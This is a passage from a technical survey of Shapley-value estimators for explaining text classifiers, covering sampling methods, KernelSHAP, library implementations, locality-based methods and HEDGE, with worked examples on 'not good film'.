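A second improvement replaced ordinary random numbers with a Sobol sequence, whose points cover the range of possibilities more evenly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested adaptive allocation alone, the Sobol sequence alone, both together, and neither, on all their pairs of models and data sets. Both techniques reduced the error for a given number of samples, but adaptive allocation reduced it much more.

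Adaptive allocation requires sampling each word separately, which takes two model calls per contribution. Going through a whole order takes only about one call per contribution but gives every word the same number of samples. If the contributions of some words vary equally and those of the others don't vary at all, separate sampling gives a smaller total squared error only when fewer than half of the words vary, even with a perfect allocation. A long review with a few decisive words may well meet this condition, but the algorithm first has to use calls on all the other words to detect this. The scores from separate sampling also no longer add up exactly to the model's output.

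The 2013 paper also tested whether the scores help people predict a model's output. In the test, 122 computer science students saw seven examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for four new cases with pencil and paper. They did this first without feature scores and then with them. Because students might improve just from repeating a task, 66 of them did a different one the second time. Errors were significantly smaller with the scores, including for these 66 students. For first-year students predicting how often crickets chirp, the average rank of the error (lower is better) was 21.25 with scores and 30.75 without.

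Students always did the task without the scores first, so practice could explain some of the gain, though Štrumbelj and Kononenko think this unlikely for such short and simple tasks. The cricket task also doesn't show that Shapley values are better than simpler scores. Chirping depended linearly on temperature alone, and changing one feature at a time gives the same scores for an additive model like this. The students mainly had to notice that two of the three columns contained zeros.

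### Sampling each coalition size separately

Much of a word's variation can come from how full the text already is when the word enters. *Stratified sampling* removes this part. Since every coalition size has the same total weight, the Shapley value is the plain average of n averages, one for each size:

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\bigl(\text{average contribution of } i \text{ to coalitions of size } s\bigr)$$

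A program can sample each size separately and then combine the results. The Python library shapiq includes a version of this method based on 2013 work by Maleki and colleagues.

In "not good film", the word "not" always contributes −0.2 to the empty coalition and −1.4 to the full pair {good, film}. Its contribution varies only when one other word is present, because that word may be "good" or "film". Dividing the samples equally among the three coalition sizes therefore reduces the number needed for a standard error of 0.05 from 144 to 48. If we knew in advance that the contribution does not vary at two of the sizes, we would need only 18 samples, one for each of those sizes and 16 for the third.

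The gain from stratification is smaller in longer texts. The contribution of "not" depends on whether "good" is present, and in a twenty-word text the number of words present is a poor predictor of that. If these two words are the only ones that interact, equal stratification removes 37% of the variance, compared with 67% in the three-word text. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues (2017) refined the 2009 method by taking more samples from the sizes with more variation. Across their test games, the gains from stratification averaged around 30% and exceeded 80% in the best case.

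### Using each call for every word

In permutation sampling, a model call helps to score only two words, the one that has just entered and the one that enters next. More recent estimators get more out of it by splitting the Shapley value into two averages:

$$\varphi_i=\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S)\bigr]$$

where S is the random set of words that come before i. The two averages do not have to use the same coalitions. The score of any coalition can therefore count towards the first average for each word in it and towards the second for each word outside it.

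SVARM (Shapley value approximation without requesting marginals) alternates between drawing coalitions for the two averages. It uses each coalition drawn for the first to update the scores of all its members, and each one drawn for the second to update the scores of all the words left out. MSR (maximum sample reuse) uses every coalition for both averages, with weights that correct for some coalitions being more likely to be drawn than others.

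The disadvantage is that the other words can now differ by chance between the two averages. "Film" never changes the score, so permutation sampling gives it exactly zero after a single order. An estimator that reuses calls may compare {good, film}, which scores 0.8, with {not}, which scores −0.2, and attribute the difference of 1.0 to "film". The error disappears only as "good" and "not" become equally common in the two averages.

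Whether reuse is worth this extra noise depends on the game. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared SVARM with permutation sampling at about 100 calls per player. SVARM was more accurate on a language model with 14 players but less accurate on all five games with 30 or more. The choice of estimator also depends on the purpose. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* reports that an estimator that approximates all the values well may not be as good at finding the k largest, which are often all that someone looking for the decisive words in a text needs.

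## KernelSHAP recasts the problem as a regression (2017)

An estimator that reuses every model call for every word can misjudge the contribution of "film" if "good" happens to appear more often in coalitions with "film" than in those without "film". Linear regression is the standard way to separate the effects of causes that vary together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used it to explain classifiers without game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then gave the weights that make the coefficients of such a regression Shapley values, and named the resulting estimator KernelSHAP.

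### LIME and its hand-picked weights

The method of Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), runs the classifier on many shortened copies of a text. For each copy it draws the number of words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. It fits a linear model to the outputs, in which the prediction for a coalition S is a constant plus one coefficient for each word in S:

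$$g(S)=\varphi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i$$

The coefficients are the scores of the words. Copies that resemble the original get more weight in the fit. Each copy's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original (cosine distance, for text) and σ is a width that someone has to choose. To keep the explanation short, LIME first picks a fixed number of words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets small coefficients to zero. It then refits the linear model on those words alone. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

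Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Among the top words for one post were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure was therefore a much less reliable measure of the classifier's quality than it seemed, and rough scores were enough to show this.

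The scores depend on σ, which has no obviously correct value. Suppose we fit LIME's linear model to all eight coalitions of "not good film", once each. If σ is so small that texts of fewer than two words carry almost no weight, the model's four coefficients match the four remaining texts exactly, and the words get their leave-one-out scores of −1.4, −0.4 and 0. If σ is so large that all eight coalitions count equally, the scores are −0.8, 0.2 and 0, so "good" changes sign. These second scores happen to equal the Shapley values, but the model also has a constant of 0.3, so it predicts −0.3 for the full text, whose actual score is −0.6.

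### The weights that give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's linear model and squared error, dropped the penalty, and replaced the weights. A coalition of s words out of n gets the weight

$$w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

and the scores are the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\varphi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

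These numbers are exactly the Shapley values of v. Fumagalli and colleagues credit this theorem to a 1988 econometrics paper by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper.

They call w the Shapley kernel. It is high for coalitions that contain very few or nearly all of the words, whereas LIME's weights are high only near the full text. In a text of twenty words, a coalition of one word or of nineteen has 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full text, so their weight is infinite and the linear model has to match both exactly, which the constraint on the sum expresses. Programs can build this constraint into the calculation or substitute a large number for infinity. A demonstration in the SHAP library's documentation uses 10,000, while Olsen and Jullum (2024)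 mention a million in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*.

### Why it works

Consider how the fit settles the *difference* between the scores of two words, i and j. At the minimum, a small change to any one score changes the squared error at the same rate as a small change to any other, since otherwise shifting some score from one word to another would improve the fit. Setting the rates for i and j equal cancels every coalition that contains both words. The coalitions that contain only one of them pair up, R ∪ {i} with R ∪ {j}, where R is a set of other words. This leaves

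$$\varphi_i-\varphi_j=\frac{\sum_R w(|R|+1)\,\bigl[v(R\cup\{i\})-v(R\cup\{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_R w(|R|+1)}.$$

The regression therefore compares words i and j alongside the same set R of other words, and averages these comparisons over the possible sets. Subtracting the coalition formula for j from the one for i shows that the difference between their Shapley values is an average of the same comparisons. In that average, every size of R has the same total weight.

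It remains to check that the Shapley kernel gives the sizes equal weight too. There are $\binom{n-2}{s-1}$ sets R that make a coalition of size s, and

$$\binom{n-2}{s-1}\,w(s)=\frac{s(n-s)}{n(n-1)}\binom{n}{s}\,w(s)=\frac1n,$$

whatever s is. All the differences between words thus agree with the Shapley values. The sum agrees because of the constraint, and so every single score agrees.

The calculation also explains the factor s(n − s). It is the number of pairs formed by one word inside a coalition of size s and one word outside it. With twenty words, a coalition of one separates 19 such pairs and a coalition of ten separates 100. Without dividing by this factor, medium-sized coalitions would have too much influence. Any other weights that depend only on size would still produce scores that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but only the Shapley kernel (or a multiple of it) guarantees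 a score of zero for a word that never changes the output.

For "not good film", n is 3, and both w(1) and w(2) are 1/3, so the six coalitions between the empty and the full text count equally. Write a, b and c for the scores of "not", "good" and "film". The constraint is a + b + c = −0.6, which allows a two-word prediction such as b + c to be rewritten as −0.6 − a. The sum of squared errors then splits into one part per word:

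$$\bigl[(a+0.2)^2+(a+1.4)^2\bigr]+\bigl[(b-0.8)^2+(b+0.4)^2\bigr]+2c^2$$

Each part has two targets, the word's score on its own and its leave-one-out score, and is smallest at their midpoint. This gives a = −0.8, b = 0.2 and c = 0, which add up to −0.6 as required and match the values from the six orders.

### Drawing coalitions instead of listing them

The full regression needs all 2^n coalitions, so by itself the theorem saves nothing. KernelSHAP saves calls by fitting the linear model to a random sample:

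1. Run the model on the full text and on the empty text. This fixes the sum of the scores.
2. Draw a coalition size s between 1 and n − 1, with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)).
3. Choose s of the words, with every choice equally likely, remove the others, and run the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Fit the linear model to the recorded outputs, with each draw counting once, under the constraint on the sum.

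The probability in step 2 is the kernel weight of a single coalition multiplied by the number of coalitions of that size. Olsen and Jullum explain that drawing the size first avoids listing the coalitions. Because the draws follow the kernel, the fit needs no further weights, and a coalition drawn three times counts three times.

For a 100-word text, about a fifth of the draws keep or remove a single word, while only about 8% keep between 40 and 60 words. Many draws are therefore nearly complete texts like those leave-one-out uses, and just as many contain only a word or two, so a classifier's output on them may mean little.

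Step 5 has a closed form. Write each drawn coalition as a column z of ones and zeros, one entry per word. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, define two averages over the m draws,

$$\hat A=\frac1m\sum_k z_kz_k^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1m\sum_k z_k\bigl(v(z_k)-v(\varnothing)\bigr),$$

and give the solution

$$\hat\varphi=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(N)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right),$$

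where **1** is a column of ones. The entry of Â for two words is the share of draws that contain both. If "film" came up together with "good" unusually often, Â records this, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for it. The fraction measures how far the scores miss the required total, and subtracting it closes the gap.

Every call contributes to every word's score this way, whether the word was present or absent. SVARM and MSR also use each call for many words, but they don't correct for which other words were present. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, report that splitting the Shapley value into two averages tends to do poorly in practice because each average has high variance, and they describe KernelSHAP as a more effective way to reuse calls.

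As in permutation sampling, all model calls can run in parallel. The number of steps in the regression is proportional to mn², about 20 million for n = 100 words and m = 2,000 draws, which is very little computation compared with 2,000 runs of a language model.

### Fewer coalitions than words

Each coalition gives one equation for the n unknown scores, and the constraint gives one more. With fewer than n − 1 different coalitions, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well, and Â has no inverse.

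Suppose the program draws only {good} and {not, film}. The first output, 0.8, directly estimates the score for "good". The second output, −0.2, implies a score of −0.4 for "good", because all three scores must sum to −0.6. The regression averages these two estimates to give "good" 0.2. The scores for "not" and "film" must then sum to −0.8, but any split fits equally well because the two words were always present or absent together. Musco and Witter break such ties by choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each word −0.4.

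A unique solution can be worse. If the draws are {not} and {good}, the only scores that fit are −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and −1.2 for "film", which is the value needed to reach the total. The constraint assigns the entire interaction between "not" and "good" to "film", the one word that has no effect. Permutation sampling with the same number of calls gives "film" exactly zero.

With few calls on a long text, KernelSHAP's estimate for each word is mostly a mixture of other words' scores, even if the model is purely additive and has no interactions to cause noise. Take a review of 150 words and 25 calls, two for the full and empty text and 23 for random coalitions. The minimum-norm least-squares solution projects the true scores onto a space of at most 24 dimensions. A word's own true score therefore has an average weight of at most 24/150, or 16%, in its estimate, and the rest comes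 from the scores of other words. Leave-one-out would recover this model exactly with 151 calls, as would one random ordering of the words.

If most words have no effect, a sample smaller than the number of words may be enough to find the few that do. LIME makes this assumption when it selects words with the lasso. It returns a short list of words even when the assumption is false, so a short list is not evidence that only a few words matter.

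### What consistency promises

Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP is *consistent*, meaning that its estimates converge to the Shapley values as the number of draws grows. They could not prove that it is unbiased, as permutation sampling is, because the formula multiplies b̂ by the inverse of Â, and both come from the same draws. They also constructed a provably unbiased version by replacing Â with its exact expected value, which depends only on n.

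They then ran both versions 250 times on one income prediction from census data. Nearly all of both versions' error was variance, and the original had much less variance and virtually no bias. The missing proof therefore matters little, and Covert and Lee recommend the original. Its advantage makes sense because Â corrects for which words actually came up together in the sample. On an additive model, the original is exact as soon as the solution is unique, while the unbiased version still has sampling noise.

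Consistency does not bound the error at any particular budget. A hundred-word text has about 10^30 coalitions, and the SHAP library evaluates 2,248 of them by default. When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, nobody had proved an error bound for KernelSHAP with a limited number of calls; they note that Chen and colleagues did so in 2025. The 2017 version of KernelSHAP also provides no error bars and no guidance on when to stop sampling. Covert and Lee approximate the error bars by assuming that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws. They prove this rate for the unbiased version, and their experiments are consistent with it for the original. The typical error then follows the same square-root rule as in permutation sampling.

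Drawing with replacement is also inefficient for short texts. "Not good film" has six coalitions to draw from, and evaluating each once gives the exact answer, but six random draws include all six only 1.5% of the time. More generally, Musco and Witter point out that the estimates can still be inaccurate after 2^n draws, when evaluating every coalition once would have given exact values.

### The experiments of 2017

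Lundberg and Lee tested the estimator on two decision trees, a dense one that used all 10 of its input features and a sparse one that used only 3 of 100. For a single prediction of each tree, they estimated one feature's score with increasing numbers of model calls, repeating the estimate 200 times at each number, and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer calls than the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values. An earlier workshop-length paper, Lundberg and Lee (2016), *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, shows the same comparison for more features. There, LIME's weights changed the size of the effects on the sparse tree and reversed their direction on the dense one, as changing σ does for "good".

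The result favours KernelSHAP, but the set-up gave it an advantage. Its regression included a lasso step, corrected for the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and lasso is ideally suited to a case where 97 features have no effect. The rival method sampled each feature separately, which takes about twice as many model calls per contribution as going through whole orderings of the features. Neither tree processed text, and any given review could resemble the sparse tree or the dense one.

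Lundberg and Lee also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide the credit for an outcome. In one task, 30 participants considered a patient with both fever and cough. The patient's sickness score was 2, but it would have been 5 with only one of the two symptoms and 0 with neither. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, halfway between its score alone, 5, and its leave-one-out score, −3. In the other task, 52 participants considered three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned one dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, whereas leave-one-out would give 1, 0 and 0.

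People's answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with the scores from LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through a neural network. This is weak evidence about explanations of text classifiers. In the first task, anyone who splits the 2 points evenly between two interchangeable symptoms arrives at the Shapley values. The second task is about sharing money among people, which is what Shapley designed the value for. The participants also knew the rule behind each outcome, while someone who needs an explanation of a language model doesn't know the rule behind its output.

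In a last experiment, Lundberg and Lee ran KernelSHAP with 50,000 samples to explain, pixel by pixel, how a network classified a handwritten digit. This gives an idea of how many samples they thought necessary.

### Two programs under one name

Most people who use KernelSHAP run either the implementation in the SHAP library, which Lundberg started, or the one in Captum. The two differ in nearly every choice that the theorem leaves open. Captum's version is a small modification of Captum's own LIME code that replaces the sampling rule, the weights and the regression.

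| | SHAP | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Default budget | 2n + 2,048 coalitions | 25 coalitions, including the full and the empty text |
| Choice of coalitions | smallest and largest sizes in full, then random ones with their complements | random, without complements |
| Default fit | selects ten features first | plain regression on all features |
| Stand-in for a missing feature | values from a background dataset | one fixed value, zero unless the user sets another |

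For a 150-word review, the default budget is 2,348 coalitions in the shap package and 25 in Captum. At the speed that Yang and colleagues measured for BERT, these would take about 36 seconds and less than half a second. Captum's documentation lists the default as 50, but the code uses 25. Both numbers are far below 149, the minimum needed to determine 150 scores, so the near-zero rank correlation that Yang and colleagues found between runs with 25 sampled inputs is about what one should expect. Captum's documentation recommends grouping the input into a small number of features. With ten phrases in place of 150 words, 25 coalitions are at least enough to make the solution unique.

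Musco and Witter describe how the SHAP library uses its larger budget. If the budget covers all coalitions of some size, the library evaluates every one of them instead of drawing at random. For 100 words, it evaluates all 200 coalitions with one word present or one word missing. The next sizes, 2 and 98, have 9,900 coalitions between them, too many for the remaining 2,048 calls, so the library uses those calls on random coalitions, each paired with its complement, the coalition of all the words it leaves out. Musco and Witter say that both measures substantially improve the estimates. The first 200 coalitions are well chosen because, together with the full and the empty text, they are the 2n + 2 calls that suffice for exact values when no three or more words interact.

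The library's selection step can undo some of this. Since version 0.47.0, the library selects ten features by default, and the scores still have to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If forty words of a review each contribute 0.02, for a total of 0.8, the ten selected words get an average score of 0.08 and the other thirty get zero. Earlier versions selected features by a statistical criterion that balances fit against the number of features, and skipped the selection if the sample covered at least 20% of all coalitions. Upgrading the library can therefore change the scores even when the model, the text and the budget stay the same. The selection step has no effect on texts of up to ten words, since the default budget covers every coalition and the selection keeps every word.

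The two stand-ins for missing words define different games and require different numbers of model evaluations. With a background dataset of 100 rows, SHAP averages 100 outputs for each coalition, so 2,248 coalitions require 224,800 evaluations.

A third implementation, the R package *kernelshap*, computes exact values for up to eight features by default. For more than eight, it combines exact calculation with paired random draws. Readers who are told only that someone "used KernelSHAP" therefore can't tell whether the scores are exact, well estimated or mostly noise, unless they also know the program, its version, the budget, the selection setting and the stand-in for missing words.

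In Captum, KernelSHAP and *Shapley Value Sampling*, the library's version of permutation sampling, both have a setting called `n_samples`, but the same value can mean very different numbers of model calls. In Shapley Value Sampling, the setting is the number of complete word orderings, so on the 150-word review a value of 25 means more than 3,700 model calls, compared with 25 in KernelSHAP.

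## Using word order and phrases to cut the cost (2018–2020)

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP treat a text as an unordered set of players, so they don't account for whether "not" is next to "good" or ninety words away. In language, words mostly modify their neighbours. If a classifier works similarly, the interaction terms of widely separated words are close to zero, and most of the 2^n coalitions add no new information. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced two methods based on this *locality assumption*, neither of which has to sample coalitions at random.

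### A window around each word

Their example comes from a negative film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" has little sentiment of its own, so its score depends on how it changes the effect of other words, especially "heartwarming" and "entertaining". L-Shapley (L for local) scores each word using only the k words on either side of it. It leaves all words outside this window W out of every coalition and computes the word's Shapley value in the smaller game. With k = 1, the window for "not" is "is not heartwarming". The score averages what "not" contributes to four coalitions of its neighbours: neither, "is", "heartwarming", and both.

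In the notation of interaction terms,

$$\hat\varphi_i=\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ T\subseteq W}}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

This is the exact formula without the terms that include words outside the window. For k = 1, L-Shapley keeps the term for "not" and "heartwarming" but drops the one for "not" and "entertaining", which are three positions apart. The scores also no longer add up to the model's output. If three adjacent words share a term, only the middle word has all three in its window, so its third is counted and the other two thirds are dropped.

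A word with 2k neighbours in its window has 2^(2k) contributions, each the difference between two model calls. Half of these calls were already made for the preceding word, so each word adds 2^(2k) new ones, which is 4 for k = 1, 16 for k = 2 and 1,024 for k = 5. The number of calls grows linearly with the length of the text but exponentially with the width of the window. On the nine-word example, k = 1 takes 32 calls, compared with 512 for all coalitions. Widening the window to k = 3, so that it covers both "not" and "entertaining", takes 256.

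### Unbroken stretches of text

Many of the coalitions inside a window are odd fragments such as "It not heartwarming", which a classifier will rarely have met in training. Chen and colleagues argue that what "not" adds to "It … heartwarming" should be close to what it adds to "heartwarming" alone. C-Shapley (C for connected) therefore uses only unbroken stretches U of the window that contain the word:

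$$\tilde\varphi_i=\sum_{U\ni i}\frac{2}{|U|\,(|U|+1)\,(|U|+2)}\,\bigl[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The weight is the probability that, when the words are added in random order, word i completes an unbroken run that is exactly U. This happens if the other words of U come before i and the two words bordering U come after it, which has probability (|U| − 1)! · 2!/(|U| + 2)! in a random ordering of these |U| + 2 words.

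A window holds (k + 1)² such stretches, so the computation per word grows with the square of k. For k = 10, that is 121 contributions per word, compared with about a million for L-Shapley.

The published formula needs correcting because it assumes that every stretch of words has two bordering words, even when the stretch reaches the end of the window or the text. For k = 1, the weights of a word in mid-text add up to only 16/30, so in a purely additive model the word would get 53% of its true score. The calculations below correct this by counting only bordering words inside the window.

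C-Shapley is related to the *Myerson value* from game theory. In 1977, Roger Myerson studied games in which players on a graph can cooperate only if links connect them. A coalition that splits into disconnected pieces is worth the sum of the pieces' values, and the Myerson value is the Shapley value of this modified game. For text, the graph is a line that links each word to the next. If the model's output for words separated by gaps equals the sum of its outputs for the separate pieces, C-Shapley with a window as wide as the text equals the Myerson value, and both equal the ordinary Shapley value.

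### What the error bounds require

Chen and colleagues prove that L-Shapley's expected error is at most 4ε and C-Shapley's at most 6ε, where ε limits how strongly a word depends statistically on words further away. If ε is zero, the scores are exact. The bound for L-Shapley requires the window to contain a set S of words, including word i, such that word i is nearly independent of everything outside S. This must hold given any or none of the other words in S, both with and without the label. C-Shapley also requires that, for any unbroken stretch in S that includes word i, word i is nearly independent of all words beyond the stretch's immediate neighbours, given the rest of the stretch.

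The proof replaces each coalition in the Shapley average with the part of it that lies in S. The value function is a log-probability, so the change is a difference of two log-ratios. One measures dependence given the label and the other measures dependence without it. Each has an expected size of at most ε, so the expected size of the change is at most 2ε. Going from S to the full window adds another 2ε to the bound, and going from the window to unbroken stretches adds 2ε more.

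These conditions are hard to meet in sentiment analysis. With two classes, a word and a distant passage can be independent both overall and within each class only if one of them is unrelated to the class. But "superb" at the start of a review makes praise at the end more likely. In a long review, the words outside the window together nearly determine the label, so ε is at least about as large as the information the word carries about the label. The bound is therefore weak for the words that matter most. It also assumes a value function that uses the true probability of the label given the words present, whereas the experiments replace the missing words with padding.

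### Three classifiers, four calls per word

Chen and colleagues allowed every method four model calls per word, which limited L-Shapley to k = 1. For C-Shapley, they used a regression with KernelSHAP's weights on all stretches of up to four words. They scored the words in 1,000 test texts per dataset, masked the highest-scoring ones, and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. This test has problems because masked texts are unnatural inputs.

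| Dataset | Classifier | Average words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | convolutional network on words | 325.6 | L-Shapley best; LIME, KernelSHAP and C-Shapley slightly behind |
| AG News | convolutional network on characters | 43.3 | L-Shapley and C-Shapley both ahead of the rest |
| Yahoo! Answers | bidirectional LSTM | 108.4 | C-Shapley clearly ahead, then LIME |

The paper puts the budget below 1,000 calls per text, but four times the IMDB average is about 1,300.

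L-Shapley succeeded on IMDB partly because of the classifier. The network's filters cover three words at a time, the same window that L-Shapley uses when k = 1. Distant words can interact only in the later layers, which combine the filters' outputs. L-Shapley did poorly on Yahoo! Answers, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the LSTM had picked up longer phrases. The right k thus depends on the model, and someone explaining an unfamiliar commercial classifier has no known filter width on which to base the choice.

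With these settings, neither method runs the model on more than four words at a time. The classifier receives a 300-word review as a series of short fragments surrounded by padding. Feng and colleagues' work on nonsensical fragments gives some reason to distrust the classifier's outputs. The model's prediction for the full review affects the L-Shapley scores only through the choice of label.

### A negation seven words away

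Suppose the classifier treats "Nobody" and "good" in "Nobody I know would call this film good" as it treated "not" and "good" earlier. "Nobody" alone scores −0.2, "good" alone scores 0.8, and having both adds a further −1.2. The other six words have no effect, so the full sentence scores −0.6.

| Method | "Nobody" | "good" | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
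| L-Shapley, any k up to 6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C-Shapley, k = 7 | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out | −1.4 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

L-Shapley misses the negation, so its scores make the sentence look positive. Widening the window to k = 7 would fix the scores, but in a long review it would take 2^14 = 16,384 calls per word. C-Shapley includes the interaction at k = 7, but only in the stretch from "Nobody" to "good". When two words are g positions apart, C-Shapley gives each of them 1/(g + 1) of their shared term instead of half. In "not a good film", where one word separates "not" and "good", each gets a third.

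Leave-one-out detects the negation in nine calls because it removes "good" while "Nobody" is still there. Averaging its scores with the single-word scores gives the exact values in 18 calls, since no three words interact here. L-Shapley with k = 1 takes 28 calls and gets the sign of the whole sentence wrong. Assuming that only a few words interact at once, or that interacting words are close together, can save calls, but only the first assumption holds for this sentence.

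### Passing credit down a tree of phrases

A method can also use the structure of a text by adding and removing whole phrases together. The *Owen value* averages a word's contributions only over orders in which the words of each group are added consecutively. In a text of twelve words, each word can join 2,048 coalitions. If the words form four phrases of three, that number falls to 8 × 4 = 32, because the other three phrases are each either complete or absent (8 combinations), while the other two words in the word's own phrase can each be present or absent (4 combinations).

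The SHAP library takes this grouping further by nesting the groups in a binary tree and applying the Shapley value again at every split, according to its *Exact explainer* documentation. Strictly, this is not the Owen value, which has a single level of groups. *Winter Values Thesis*, a master's thesis about the method, traces the version with several levels to Winter (1989). A contributor on GitHub also objected that the method does not compute Owen values. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* calls the results "binary winter values", but the main documentation still uses Owen's name.

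The Partition explainer implements this. At each split, it runs the model once with the left part added and once with the right part added. It then scores each part with and without the other present, so every split takes two calls and produces four smaller tasks. A balanced tree takes about 2n²/3 calls for n words, which is 42 for eight words and 15,000 for a 150-word review. SHAP's documentation describes this growth as quadratic, but a lopsided tree can take far more calls.

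The documentation notes that the tree's scores match ordinary Shapley values for linear models. They also match for any tree when words interact only in pairs, because some split separates the two words and divides their term in half. The distance between the words makes no difference, so the tree gives "Nobody" and "good" their exact Shapley values, −0.8 and 0.2. The scores can differ when three or more words interact. If "not", "very" and "good" share a term and the tree joins "very good" first, "not" gets half of the term and the other two get a quarter each, instead of a third each. Mosca and colleagues describe the explainer as a faster version of KernelSHAP, but the two can converge to different numbers even with unlimited calls.

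In practice the budget usually runs out before every word has its own score. An older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py* stops at 500 model calls by default. Spread evenly, these would complete four levels of splits, dividing a 150-word review into 16 blocks of about nine words. The program instead splits the parts with the largest effects first. Any part left unsplit at the end keeps a single score, which its words share equally. SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation defends this for text, where giving credit to a contiguous chunk makes sense.

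A developer's debugging notes in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, work through the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The classifier, a small relative of BERT, gave the positive label a probability close to 1. On the log-odds scale, "if you have no taste." lowers the score by 2.34 on its own but raises it by 0.33 when "What a great movie!" is already present. The average, −1.00, is split equally among the block's six tokens, including the full stop, so each receives −0.17. These scores don't distinguish between the words in the clause, but a reader of the highlighted text might conclude that "you" counts for as much as "no". The notes also record that the program needlessly ran the model four times on each version of the sentence, because the tree splits off the two special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the input, which doesn't change the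 text the model receives.

### HEDGE and the weakest link

The Partition explainer fixes its tree before it looks at the model's behaviour. HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, introduced, derives the tree from the model:

1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. For every possible cut, measure the interaction between the two parts: the output with both, minus the outputs with only one of them, plus the output with neither. Average this over which of the neighbouring spans are present.
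3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction. Run the classifier on each new span alone and record how far the predicted class leads the next best.
4. Repeat until only single words remain.

HEDGE applies locality in step 2 by considering only two neighbouring spans, so checking one cut takes up to 16 model calls. A program that rechecks every cut in every round makes n(n − 1)/2 checks for n words, or 190 for twenty words. Chen, Zheng and Ji say the number of model calls is proportional to n, but this is true only of the scoring in step 3.

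For the negative review "a waste of good performance", HEDGE identifies "waste of good" as the most important span, which explains why "good" did not make the review positive. In another review, the tree for BERT isolates "not a bad" at the first step, while the tree for an LSTM that misclassified the review does not connect "not" with "bad".

Chen, Zheng and Ji compared word scores by deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the words and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. They also showed nine people the top-scoring words or phrases from 100 IMDB reviews and asked them to guess what an LSTM had predicted.

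| Method | Drop, BERT on short reviews (SST) | Drop, BERT on IMDB | Correct guesses, LSTM on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.411 | 89% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.335 | 82% |
| Sampling (Štrumbelj and Kononenko) | 0.462 | 0.355 | 78% |
| L-Shapley | 0.435 | 0.347 | 75% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | 0.223 | 56% |
| C-Shapley | 0.410 | 0.331 | 73% |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.060 | 85% |

HEDGE comes first in every column, but the two columns for BERT don't use its tree. They use scores for single words, which HEDGE gets by running the classifier on each word alone. This crude score beat every Shapley estimator, which is a reason to doubt the test as much as the estimators. In the human study, HEDGE could show phrases of up to five words, while most of its rivals showed single words, and a phrase gives people more information.

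The BERT columns also show little sign of whatever advantage L-Shapley and C-Shapley had in 2018 on convolutional networks and LSTMs. On the short reviews, both did worse than leave-one-out, although they did better on a second measure, the change in log-odds after masking.

### Does locality hold in transformers?

Transformers have no built-in three-word window. Attention can relate any two tokens directly, so whether distant words interact depends on what the model has learned. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured these interactions in GPT-2 and BERT on Wikipedia sentences of up to 50 tokens. For each pair of tokens, they compared the model's word predictions with both tokens present, with either one replaced by padding, and with both replaced.

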